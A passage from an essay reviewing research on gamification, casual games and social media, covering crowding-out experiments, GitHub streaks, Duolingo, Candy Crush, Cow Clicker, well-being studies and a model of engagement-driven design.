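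The same badge could make someone feel capable or pressured, so the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. The Gamification Research Network's *Gamification Absolved?* (2014) argues that researchers should test the steps by which gamification works, not only whether it works. For a badge, that would mean asking people which they felt, then checking whether their answers predict what they do next.

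### The crowding-out experiments

In a typical experiment on crowding out, researchers reward some people for working on an interesting task, such as a puzzle, and have others do it for no reward. They then leave each person alone with the puzzle and other things to do. If the rewarded group spends less of this free time on the puzzle than the unrewarded group, the reward seems to have weakened their interest.

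Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined the results of 128 studies. People did less of a task in their free time if researchers had earlier rewarded them for working on it (d = −0.40), for finishing it (−0.36) or for doing it well (−0.28), where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means that the average unrewarded person did more than about 66 per cent of the rewarded people. Rewards for working on a task or finishing it also lowered people's reported interest in it, but these effects were less than half as large. Positive feedback made people more likely to continue.

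An earlier meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce (1994) concluded that the harm was minimal and mattered little for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that this analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions wrong. Cameron objected that Deci's categories were too broad, and divided rewards into seven types. Bai and colleagues explain that these types distinguish, for example, a reward for each puzzle solved from one for beating a set score or other people.

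It is unclear how this dispute applies to points and badges. Users expect them, as people expected the rewards that did harm, but most points are worth nothing outside the app and, like praise, tell users how they are doing. A streak resembles a reward for simply doing the task, which had the largest negative effect in the 1999 analysis. A badge for passing a difficult test is closer to praise. If those results carry over, streaks should do more damage than badges for skill.

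Most direct tests of points have not found crowding out. The study discussed in *Gamification Absolved?* found that points, levels and leaderboards did not by themselves undermine people's interest. *Gamification is not just fun* describes a study by Mohanty and Christopher in which the same three features led people to do more but did not make them more interested or feel more competent. Interest tended to fall, however, among learners who saw the features as tools for competing or tracking performance.

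### What happened when GitHub removed its streaks

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each programmer's profile used to show how many days in a row she had contributed and her longest run so far. GitHub removed both counters without warning on 19 May 2016. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) used the change as a natural experiment, which is an event that researchers didn't arrange but can study much like an experiment of their own.

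Moldon and colleagues reconstructed the daily contribution streaks of 433,138 programmers from GitHub's public records. A contribution could be a change to code, a proposed change to someone else's project or a report of a problem. They removed most automated accounts. They also kept only people whose location they could infer, because a change made on Monday evening in San Francisco has a Tuesday timestamp in the records.

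Many programmers gave up their streaks after the counters disappeared, and long streaks remained rarer. Among streaks that lasted at least 14 days, 4.4 per cent of those begun in early 2016 went on to exceed 100 days, compared with 2.0 per cent of those begun in early 2017. Most streaks had always been short, though. Streaks begun on the Monday before the change lasted 2.33 days on average, and those begun on the Monday after lasted 2.30.

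The counters also seem to have kept some people working on days they would otherwise have taken off, though the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of the effect. In the year after the change, the share of contributions made at weekends fell from 21.88 to 21.79 per cent for all programmers, or by about one contribution in every thousand. Among people who had managed a streak of at least 20 days, it fell from 24.33 to 23.99 per cent. Moldon and colleagues estimated an immediate drop of 9.9 percentage points when they compared one week on either side of the change, but only 2.4 points when they compared three. When they repeated the analysis with false dates, no earlier week in 2016 produced as large a drop as the real one, but some weeks in September and October produced similar ones.

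Days on which a programmer made exactly one contribution are the clearest evidence of work done just to keep a streak. They made up 36 per cent of days in streaks of at least 60 days in the year before the change, and 32 per cent in the year after. Near the end of a streak, when people had more to lose, the share rose to over 40 per cent before the change and about 36 per cent after it.

Most single-contribution days therefore had some other cause. A programmer may spend all day on one difficult change, or fix a small mistake because someone needs it fixed. Moldon and colleagues think contributions made to save a streak were unlikely to be useful, but they didn't measure the quality of anyone's work. The people who kept up long streaks without a counter may also have differed from those who kept them up with one.

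Not everyone depended on the counter. Streaks of more than 200 days didn't become rarer right after the counters were removed. Moldon and colleagues also looked at over 1,600 people who had copied a template for a challenge such as coding every day for 100 days. Many stopped within days of the removal, but others reached the 100-day goal they had chosen, and a good number of those quit before day 105. Many had a journal for recording their progress.

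The counters may also have led people to copy their friends' streaks. Before the change, 38.6 per cent of programmers who had ever kept a streak of eight days or more were connected to someone else who had. A year later the figure was 26.5 per cent. Moldon and colleagues take this as evidence that people had been imitating their friends, but the later figure covers only streaks from the previous 12 months, so the shorter period may explain some of the fall.

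None of this shows crowding out in the psychologists' sense. Suppose a programmer used to write code for pleasure five days a week, and the counter got her to work on all seven. If she goes back to five when it disappears, the counter was an ordinary incentive that stopped working, but if she drops to three, it damaged her interest in coding. Moldon and colleagues couldn't tell these cases apart because they had no data from before GitHub introduced the counters. GitHub also left the coloured calendar of daily activity on every profile, so some of the incentive to contribute every day remained.

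### Measuring a walk

Etkin (2016) came closer to testing whether measuring an enjoyable activity makes it less enjoyable. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments in which people coloured, read or walked, and some tracked how much they did. Tracking made people do more but enjoy it less, and they did less once the tracking stopped.

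Coglode's *Measurement Paradox* describes an experiment in which 95 students spent a day walking for leisure. One group could choose to wear a working pedometer, while the other wore pedometers that the researchers had sealed shut. Everyone then rated how much they enjoyed walking. Because the first group could decline the pedometer, resentment at having to count their steps is unlikely to explain the result.

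In a passage that Augustin quotes in *Research Design Connection*, Etkin argues that measuring an enjoyable activity draws attention to output, which makes the activity feel more like work. Participants in her experiments were not offered a prize. The experiments are closer to play than most research on gamification because they involved colouring pictures, which people usually do because they like it. On Finnis's account, a walk taken to raise a number loses some of what made it play, even if the walker covers more ground.

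Her results are also averages, so they may not apply to people like Connor, the hiker with the 300-mile target, who chose his own number rather than getting it from a researcher as Etkin's participants did. A day with a pedometer can't show how someone will feel after wearing one for a year, when they may have stopped looking at it.

### Duolingo and gamified courses

Duolingo, a language-learning app launched in 2012, uses almost all of these rewards. Users earn experience points (XP) for completing lessons and keep a streak by practising every day. Each week the app also puts them at random into leagues of 30 people, who compete with each other even though they may be learning different languages at different levels.

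For *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, Hadi Mogavi, Guo and colleagues (2022) analysed 357 posts and 30,618 comments from Duolingo's forums and interviewed 15 users. One user complained of dropping out of the top league after earning "only" 800 XP in a week. At the time, Duolingo described a goal of 50 XP a day, or 350 a week, as extreme. Another user practised until three in the morning to keep up with the competition and strained a wrist and shoulder.

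Some Duolingo users came to see new material as a nuisance. When the app added lessons, people who had already collected every reward complained that they had more to do before their collection was complete again. One interviewee, who had spent many nights "XP farming", or collecting points as efficiently as possible, recalled "seeing real learning as an obstacle to my success in gamification". Another had cheated at Chinese to climb the leaderboard, and when he stopped cheating, he got most of his answers wrong.

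These accounts fit Nguyen's description of value capture, but they don't show how common it is. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues interviewed only people who had misused the app's rewards, 15 in all. Complaints about misuse made up about 21 per cent of the forum material, but they had found that material by searching for words such as "cheat", "useless" and "harmful". They also didn't give anyone a language test. Vlatckaia (2025) studied 23,000 Reddit comments about Duolingo for a thesis and similarly concluded that its rewards encourage use but create pressures that can harm people's interest. That study also relied on what users chose to write.

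Losing a streak can also end the learning. One forum user's brother abandoned his account after losing a 110-day streak. The streak may have helped him learn more by keeping him going on some of those days. Or he might have carried on for years if missing one day hadn't felt like losing everything. To find out whether streaks help people learn, researchers would have to give them to some learners at random and test everyone's Spanish a year later.

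In support of streaks, the educational website Khan Academy reports in *Keeping your streak alive* that half a million students kept a streak going in one week, and that students who use streaks complete more lessons. But keen students complete more lessons anyway and are more likely to keep a streak, so the comparison doesn't show that streaks helped.

Hanus and Fox (2015), in *Assessing the effects of gamification in the classroom*, compared two courses over time, one of them gamified. Students in the gamified course became less motivated, less satisfied and felt less empowered as learners than students in the other. Crowding out would explain this result, but with only two courses, the gamified one may have gone worse for an unrelated reason.

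### Evidence that gamified lessons work

Gamification looks much better when researchers combine many classroom studies. In *The Gamification of Learning*, Sailer and Homner (2019) found that it improved students' learning by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.49, a measure similar to d). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in a gamified class did better than about 69 per cent of students in an ordinary one. This estimate came from 19 studies with 1,686 participants and held up in the more rigorous studies alone. The benefits for motivation (0.36) and behaviour such as participation (0.25) were smaller and less stable.

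Newer analyses also find gains in motivation. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025) estimates that gamification raised schoolchildren's desire for outside rewards and their interest in the work itself by similar amounts (0.713 and 0.638). Interest in the work should have fallen if points simply replaced it with a desire for rewards.

The evidence is weaker in mathematics. In *Gamification on Mathematics Engagement and Motivation in Secondary School and Higher Education*, Ratinho, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, only four of which reported negative effects. Across the 11 studies they could combine, the average gain in motivation was 0.383. When they left out the lower-quality studies, it fell to 0.107 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.368 to 0.581). They consider their result robust because this range overlaps the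 original one, but the range is also compatible with no benefit or moderate harm.

In one of the negative studies, students who ranked low or couldn't earn the badges lost interest. In another, competition reduced the motivation of students who were already keen. The second result is what we would expect from crowding out, since a reward can't destroy an interest a student never had. But across the 11 studies, competitive designs did no worse on average than others.

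Bai and colleagues looked at gamified classes that also offered material rewards, from small gifts to extra marks. The best results tended to come from small rewards for doing better than other students, but only two of their 16 studies compared gamified classes with and without such rewards. In the other 14, the effect of the rewards can't be separated from that of the points.

These findings conflict less with the laboratory experiments than they seem to. Deci and colleagues found the largest effects in what people did after the rewards stopped, whereas a class test measures what students learned while they were still earning points. A student could learn more algebra this term and still be less likely to open a mathematics book in the summer. Teachers also choose most of the material in a classroom, so students can't collect points by repeating last year's work, whereas Duolingo users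 can collect them by repeating old lessons.

### When points help

Sailer and Homner draw on a theory by the psychologist Richard Landers, which holds that points can improve learning only if the behaviour they reward leads to learning and the lessons are already good. Points for taking careful notes, for example, should help if careful notes improve learning. To see how this condition can fail, suppose an app offers a learner two lessons, one that mostly repeats words she knows and one full of new words.

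| | Easy lesson | Hard lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Points | 20 | 30 |
| New words she remembers a month later | 1 | 6 |
| Points per minute | 4 | 3 |
| Words per minute | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The hard lesson gives more points than the easy one, so the scoring may look fair to its designers. But in half an hour a learner can do six easy lessons for 120 points or three hard ones for 90. If she wants to win her league, she will choose the easy lessons and remember 6 new words instead of 18. The app could remove this temptation by awarding more than 40 points for the hard lesson, if its designers knew how many words she would remember.

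Even the badly designed score can increase how much someone learns. Suppose that without points, a learner would do one hard 10-minute lesson a day and remember 6 words. If the points get her to spend 40 minutes on easy lessons instead, she will remember 8. This would look like a success in a study that compared only the number of words, although she spent four times as long to learn two more. If she does just one easy lesson each night to keep her streak, she will remember only one word.

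Points are therefore safest when the only sensible way to earn them produces what the person wants, as in the exercise and paperwork that best suit McGonigal's argument. They are riskier when users can choose between easy and useful ways to earn them, as they can on Duolingo, or when enjoying the activity is part of what makes it good. If the app makes learning Italian feel like work, someone who needs it for an exam next month loses little, but someone who took it up because she loved the sound of it could lose that pleasure even if she learns more words.

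## Are compulsive casual games still play?

Someone who studies Italian for the points still learns some Italian. A casual game, one that is easy to learn and suits short sessions, usually has no such by-product. People play it because they like it, so if they stop liking it but keep playing, it is hard to say what they get from it.

### How a casual game brings people back

In Candy Crush Saga, a free phone game, the player swaps sweets to line up three or more matching ones. She has a fixed number of moves to meet a goal, such as clearing all the jelly, and if she runs out she has to repeat the level. After a few failures the game locks her out for a set time, such as half an hour, unless she pays to continue. She can also buy extra moves. *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* (Larche, Musielak and Dixon, 2016) cites figures showing that the game had 93 million daily players in 2014. Fewer than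 3 per cent of players bought anything, and those buyers spent about $23 a month on average. A design can therefore make a lot of money even if it has no effect on most players.

In *Cows, Clicks, Ciphers, and Satire*, Tyler (2015) describes how players of FarmVille, which Zynga launched on Facebook in 2009, clicked on plots of land to plough, plant and harvest them. Ripe crops withered if the player didn't return within a certain period. This gave players a reason to return even when they would rather not, unlike a Candy Crush lockout, which makes players wait for something they want to do. By March 2010, 31 million people were playing FarmVille every day.

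Players could also pay to speed up their farms, and a company that sells a way to skip tedium has a reason to make parts of its game tedious. *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players* discusses games that offer a choice between a long, unpleasant grind and a payment to avoid it. In earlier interviews, players of games designed to drive spending described problems with money, mood, work or study, sleep and relationships. Some of these problems came from the time they spent playing rather than the money they spent.

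Other games sell random rewards, such as loot boxes. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1 per cent chance of containing the costume a player wants. On average she will need to buy 100 boxes, for $200. But about 37 per cent of people who buy 100 boxes still won't have the costume (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the odds stay the same, their next box is no more likely to contain it than their first was, although many will feel that they are due a win.

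### The machine zone

Slot machines offered random rewards long before phones did. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent 15 years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design*. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, she found that the machines' steady rhythm draws players into a trancelike "machine zone", where they lose track of their worries, other people and their own bodies. Schüll describes an industry that tries to increase "time on device", a form of engagement.

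MIT News describes Mollie, a hotel worker in Schüll's book who spent whole pay cheques on two-day sessions of video poker and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. "I'm not playing to win," she told Schüll; she wanted to stay in the zone.

Like Nguyen's striving players, Mollie didn't care much about winning, but they enjoy the struggle, while she wanted a state in which nothing mattered. She may still have been playing a game in Suits's sense, since a video poker player has to choose which cards to keep, and choosing well makes her money last longer. Whether she was playing in Finnis's sense is less clear, because she wanted to continue for the sake of continuing but also used the machine to get away from everything else.

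Schüll's account doesn't show how many Candy Crush players experience a similar trance. A slot machine lets a gambler continue for as long as she has money, whereas Candy Crush interrupts a player who keeps losing and may then charge her to resume. FarmVille's crops took time to grow, so players kept returning more because of what they thought about between visits than because of a trance.

### Near misses in Candy Crush

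A slot machine produces a near miss when two of the three symbols needed for a big win line up and the third stops just above or below the line. *Gambling and virtual reality* describes studies of simulated slot machines in which people gambled more when about 30 per cent of outcomes were near misses. Candy Crush also draws attention to near misses. A losing player sees that she is out of moves and, if she came close, how few jellies she still needed.

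Larche and colleagues studied how experienced players react to these messages. They recruited 60 students who had reached at least level 70 and had them play the real game for about half an hour, on levels a little below their personal best. After each round, the students rated their frustration and their urge to continue. The researchers counted a loss as a near miss if the game displayed a message that the player had been within three moves of winning.

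Near misses raised players' heart rates more than other losses did, and players found them slightly more frustrating. Players also reported a stronger urge to continue after near misses than after other losses, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 2 to 14, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). The urge was not significantly stronger after a near miss than after a win. Players moved on about as quickly after near misses as after other losses, in just under two seconds.

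Larche and colleagues suggest that near misses may lead people to play longer than they intended, but they didn't measure how long anyone chose to play. They also left out the lockouts, so they couldn't test whether near misses lead people to pay. Because they used the real game, they couldn't control who got a near miss. *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* reports a better-controlled experiment with scratch cards, in which researchers gave half the players a near miss and the other half an ordinary loss. The urge to gamble rose sharply in the near-miss group and fell in the other.

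A near miss on a scratch card doesn't help predict whether the next card will win. In Candy Crush, a player who finishes two jellies short may be getting better at the level, although luck matters too because new sweets fall at random. If so, wanting another try is quite reasonable. A climber who falls just below the summit also wants another try, and Hurka would see nothing wrong with that. An urge to continue is therefore poor evidence that a game has stopped being play. It would be more worrying if a company made near misses happen more often, or if players who wanted to stop found that they couldn't.

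### Cow Clicker

The game designer Ian Bogost explains in *Cow Clicker* that he made the game of that name in 2010 for a seminar at New York University, where he was due to argue against Facebook games. He thought a working example might clarify his objections better than theory alone. The player gets a picture of a cow and can click it once every six hours. Each click earns a point, also called a "click". She can pay to click again sooner, announce her clicks on Facebook, and invite friends to her pasture so that she earns points from their clicks too.

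Bogost kept FarmVille's timers, payments and use of friends but removed the farm, so players had no crops to choose or fields to arrange. They could get other cows, but Tyler notes that these differed only in colouring and did not affect the game.

Bogost had four complaints about games like FarmVille. They treated friends as resources, and they relied on compulsion. They asked so little of players, and let them pay to skip so much of it, that he called them "games you don't have to play". They also spoiled people's time away from the game by making them worry about what they were missing. He did not argue that they weren't really games. He made an exception for games that people play to relax, such as Solitaire and the tile-matching game *Bejeweled*. Candy Crush is also a tile-matching game, so his criticism of FarmVille doesn't automatically apply to it, although its lockouts and payments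 might have bothered him.

More than 50,000 people played Cow Clicker, and many either missed the joke or didn't mind it. The radio reporter PJ Vogt interviewed Cindy Barrett, who was getting about 10 clicks a week while her brother got 12. She made friends with the top players, who taught her how to get more, and within a day she had about 200. Other players wrote poems about cow clicking and printed T-shirts, and one made portraits of her cow-clicking friends. Leigh Alexander, a friend of Bogost's, reported in Kotaku that people paid Bogost about $20 for a cow identical to the free one except that it faced the other way.

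Bogost became caught up in the game himself. He added cows that players asked for, and realized that he was worrying about what players thought even when he was away from the game. In 2011 he started a countdown to what he called the Cowpocalypse. Game Developer published his announcement that every click would take 30 seconds off the clock and payments would add time. Several players paid at the last minute to postpone the end, but the clock ran out on 7 September and the cows vanished, leaving only their shadows.

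Some people went on clicking where their cows had been. When one player complained that the game was no longer much fun, Bogost replied that it hadn't been much fun before. Nobody seems to have counted the people who kept clicking or asked why they did it. Compulsion may explain it, but some may have been enjoying the joke. Bogost came to think that many of the serious players "just like clicking a cow sometimes".

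The Cow Clicker story is also weak evidence that optimization makes games hollow. Tyler says Bogost built the game in three days, and press coverage brought in many of its players. Bogost copied its timers and payments from games that companies had tuned, but the players supplied much of what made the game enjoyable.

### What remains without an obstacle

If playing a game means choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles, as Suits thought, Cow Clicker is barely a game. Its main obstacle was the six-hour wait between clicks. A player who never paid could click her own cow at most 28 times a week, and only if she also clicked during the night. Barrett and her brother clicked far less than that, so they had something to compete over. But the main difficulty was remembering to come back, and Hurka would give little credit for repeating such an easy step. The enjoyment Barrett describes came from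 beating her brother.

Cow Clicker let players pay to skip the wait between clicks, which removed even this obstacle. Hurka's climber, by contrast, would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit. Candy Crush's payments are harder to judge. A player who pays to end a lockout gets back to the puzzle, much as she might pay for another hour on a tennis court. Buying extra moves makes the puzzle easier, and a player who keeps buying them to get past levels she dislikes is paying to avoid part of the game.

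Idle games, also called incremental games, take this further because they run mostly without the player. In *Cookie Clicker* (2013), the player clicks on a biscuit to make more biscuits, then spends them on machines that make biscuits without her. The game can involve real choices, though it sounds emptier than *Cow Clicker*. Suppose she makes 10 biscuits a second and wants a factory that costs 6,000. Saving up for it takes 600 seconds. If she first spends 600 biscuits on an oven that makes 2 more a second, she will have the oven after 60 seconds and the factory 500 seconds later, which is 40 seconds sooner than if she had only saved. A player who works this out is solving a small problem for fun. If she copies the best order from a guide, or no longer cares which machine comes next, she is mostly watching a number rise.

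*Banana* is a free game released on the online store Steam in 2024. The player clicks on a picture of a banana, and every few hours she receives a virtual banana that she can sell to other users, usually for a few cents. In June 2024, Steam counted more than 900,000 accounts running it at once, which made it one of the most played games on the site. But many of those accounts were bots that people ran to collect bananas. Neither a bot nor a person who leaves the program open for the money is playing, so Steam's player count was a poor measure of how many people were. Someone who collects bananas because she likes the pictures has a hobby, but the game gives her almost nothing to overcome.

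### Whether good games get played more

A game can also be judged by whether it meets players' psychological needs. In *The motivational pull of video games* (2006), Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski used self-determination theory to study why people play. They found that people enjoyed games more when they felt competent and free while playing. Among players of online multiplayer games, meeting all three needs in the theory (competence, freedom and connection) was associated with more enjoyment and with future play. By this standard, an easy game that leaves people feeling capable could be better than a hard one they feel they have to keep playing.

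Companies could safely tune their games for playing time if good games were also the ones people played most. *All BANG, little buck*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, tested this link by comparing 555 American players' daily reports with records of their activity on several gaming platforms. It also analysed 102,000 sessions by about 9,000 players of *PowerWash Simulator*, a relaxed game about hosing dirt off things. People felt better when a game met their needs, but this barely predicted whether they would play again soon, how long they would play or how quickly they would return.

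These results support the critics' claim that engagement is a poor measure of good play. A designer who keeps whichever version people play longest learns little about which one satisfies them. But the results don't show that people play less satisfying games for longer, which a superstimulus argument would also need.

### Whether more hours make players worse off

Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that people feel worse when they play more, which we might expect if games took the place of better things. For *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, they obtained records of playing time from seven publishers and surveyed 38,935 players up to three times over six weeks. An extra hour of play a day was associated with a change of about 0.03 points on a 13-point scale of how people felt (95 per cent credible interval −0.09 to 0.16). They estimate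 that the average player would have to play 10 more hours a day to notice a difference.

Why people played seemed to matter more. Players who came to enjoy a game more for its own sake later reported greater life satisfaction, by 0.18 points out of 10 for each extra point of enjoyment on a seven-point scale. Those who came to feel more pressure to play reported less, by 0.11 points, though this estimate was also compatible with no effect. Finnis's account of play might lead us to expect this pattern, but the effects are small. People who felt more pressure were also more likely to drop out of the study, and at most 3 per cent of the players each publisher invited took part.

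None of the seven games was a casual phone game. They included the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport* and the space game *Eve Online*. The closest was probably *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, an undemanding game about island life that runs in real time and gives players a bonus for checking in every day. An earlier study of that game and a shooting game, *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021), found that people who played more felt slightly better.

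*Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) uses "casual" to describe players rather than games. The study covered 703 American adults and 150 Nintendo Switch games, all published by Nintendo or its close partners. More than half of the players hadn't played any of these games in the two weeks before the survey. Playing time didn't predict well-being, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter. People who thought gaming supported the rest of their lives reported greater well-being. Gaming may have helped them, or people who already feel good may judge their habits more favorably.

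The newer public dataset *Open Play* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. It contains 1.5 million hours of play across more than 10,000 titles, but only 95 people supplied data from iPhones or iPads and 77 from Android devices, and these data show total daily playing time without identifying the games. The researchers also excluded anyone who hadn't recently played on a console or through Steam, so someone who plays only Candy Crush couldn't have taken part. These studies are good evidence against a general fear of video games, but they provide very little evidence about the games that worried Bogost.

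### Light play as rest

Many people who play Candy Crush after work aren't looking for a challenge. Aristotle thought that people need amusement as a form of rest because they can't work continuously. If an evening game is a form of rest, it doesn't have to be difficult, and Hurka's objection to easy games doesn't apply.

Ballou and colleagues suggest that gaming may be a way for most players to recover from the day's stresses, without much long-term effect. They add that most people have other activities that would do them about as much good. If so, a player loses little by spending an hour matching sweets instead of watching television, and the game isn't replacing a better kind of play. Their data are only weak evidence that playing is restful. People who had played in the previous hour or two tended to feel better, but only 30 participants had played within six hours of the survey. People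 who have just been playing are also more likely to have the evening off, which could explain why they felt better.

The defense works better for some designs than for others. A player can leave Solitaire untouched for a month and lose nothing, but FarmVille's crops would wither. A player who sets an alarm to harvest them is not resting, even if the clicking takes little effort. Lockouts are less clear-cut, because a forced break may help a tired player stop for the night. Researchers could give two groups the same game, with timers and paid skips in only one group's version, and ask players each morning how well they had rested.

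## Are users worse off by their own judgement?

If someone plays Candy Crush until midnight instead of sleeping, an economist who relies on revealed preference would infer that she valued the game more than sleep. The next morning, she might say she wished she had gone to bed. Her answer is evidence of her reflective preference, or what she wants when she thinks about the habit as a whole.

When people's choices and their later judgements disagree, it isn't obvious which to believe. People often choose badly when they are tired, but they also give survey answers that sound respectable. Economists have therefore looked for choices that people make calmly, in advance and with money at stake. Most of this research is about social networks, so it is a poor guide to streaming or casual games.

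### What people charge to leave

Facebook costs nothing to use, so sales figures can't show how much its users value it. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) instead asked people whether they would give up a service for a given sum. They carried out some of the choices for real, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month.

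The $48 figure is high for a free product, which suggests that users value it. But it doesn't show why they want to keep it. A smoker would probably also want money to go a month without cigarettes. One user might ask for $48 because she loves her cousins' photographs, and another because he can't imagine an evening without scrolling.

The figure also depends on people's predictions of what a month without Facebook would be like, since most who name a price haven't recently spent one. To check those predictions, researchers have to pay people to leave and then ask them how it went.

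### What happened when people left

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 Facebook users. They randomly chose some of those who were willing to leave and paid them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. People said they watched more television alone but also spent more time with friends and family. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, though they knew less about the news.

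Afterwards, these people used Facebook less than the comparison group, and they wanted less money to give it up again. Some of them had evidently overestimated how much they would miss it. This kind of later judgement would support Yudkowsky's superstimulus account, although people may also have missed Facebook less because they had found other ways to keep in touch.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment from the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. It involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. After the election, they asked how much of the past four weeks people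 had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

The group that left Facebook for six weeks felt better than the comparison group by 0.060 standard deviations. If these scores follow a bell curve, the average person who left felt better than about 52 per cent of the comparison group. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political. In a review they cite for comparison, the average psychological treatment improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 most, and leaving Instagram young women, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance.

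They also paid some participants to let them track which apps they used. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. This casts some doubt on the earlier finding that people saw more of their friends, which relied on self-reported time use. Former Facebook users may have spent a little more time offline, but Allcott and colleagues expect no such change among those who left Instagram. Tracking can't show whether someone is using her phone alone or beside a friend. Participants could also still use WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, so some may have spent the extra time writing to friends.

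The volunteers had all agreed to leave the apps for $25 a week or less, which excluded the people most attached to them. Meta employees co-wrote the study, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication. The researchers also tried the usual method of comparing heavy and light users without an experiment, and its answers were wrong in unpredictable directions. This is a reason for caution about the many surveys that link social media use to unhappiness.

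### Longer sessions, smaller benefits

A person can feel much the same with or without an app and still use it more than she wants to. In *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. On that estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend about 69 without those problems.

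The estimate comes from an experiment in which people who could set limits on their future screen time used social media substantially less. People who were paid to cut back for a while kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Participants were partly unaware of their own self-control problems. Robin Hanson, in his reply to Yudkowsky, thought anyone calling for regulation had to show such unawareness. But the estimate implies that people would endorse more than two-thirds of the time they spend on social media.

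A company can increase the unwanted part without meaning to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been kind, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the chips away.

In their model, a user watching videos has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each video has a probability p of pulling her straight on to the next one, whether or not she still wants to watch. Only if it doesn't can her reflective self decide to stop. There is also a probability q, after each video, that she is still interested. While she is interested, a video is worth v to her on average, and watching it costs her W, the value of what she could otherwise have done with the time. Once she has lost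 interest, further videos are worth nothing to her but still cost W. On average:

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. She then wants to watch 10 videos on average and gains 0.5 from each. If p = 0.5, she watches one more than she wanted, so her net benefit is 5 − 1 = 4. The company now tests one change that makes the videos harder to stop watching and another that keeps her interested for longer.

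| | Original | Harder to stop | Interesting for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.923 |
| Videos she wants | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Videos she doesn't want | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total watched | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Net benefit | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |

If the company measures only the length of her sessions, the two changes look equally successful. Yet she gets three-quarters less benefit from the videos when they are made harder to stop, and more benefit when they are made more interesting.

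If the company keeps making the videos harder to stop, her sessions grow until p reaches about 0.83. At that point she watches 15 videos on average and gains nothing overall. If p rises any further, she is better off never opening the app, so she quits. Until then, the company sees only steady growth. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the version with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

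But videos that are harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 1.3 + 0.4p, with W and q as before. The user's benefit then rises from 3 when p = 0 to 4 when p = 0.5, but falls to zero when p is about 0.87. A company that kept tuning for longer sessions would at first improve its product and then make it worse.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but fails because it treats the time they spend as evidence of what they want. This supports Narayanan's view that profit is only part of the explanation. But the model doesn't show whether any real app has passed the point where longer sessions do harm. It also assumes that the reflective self is always right. Someone who plans never to watch anything silly may be too strict with herself, if Aristotle is right that people need amusement as rest.

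### When leaving alone is worse than staying

In Kleinberg's model, a user who expects opening the app to leave her worse off doesn't open it. In practice, she might keep using an app she wishes nobody had, because everyone she knows is on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 1,000 US college students.

The researchers asked each student how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. They told students that an offer would later be drawn at random, and that a student would receive it only if it at least matched the amount she had asked for. Asking for more than she needed couldn't raise the offer, but it could make her miss one she would have been glad to accept, so her best strategy was to answer honestly.

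They then asked how much she would want if they were also paying the other participating students at her university to leave. Finally, they asked whether she would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participating students, including her, to deactivate their accounts together.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
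| To quit when others are also offered payment | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| For everyone to quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

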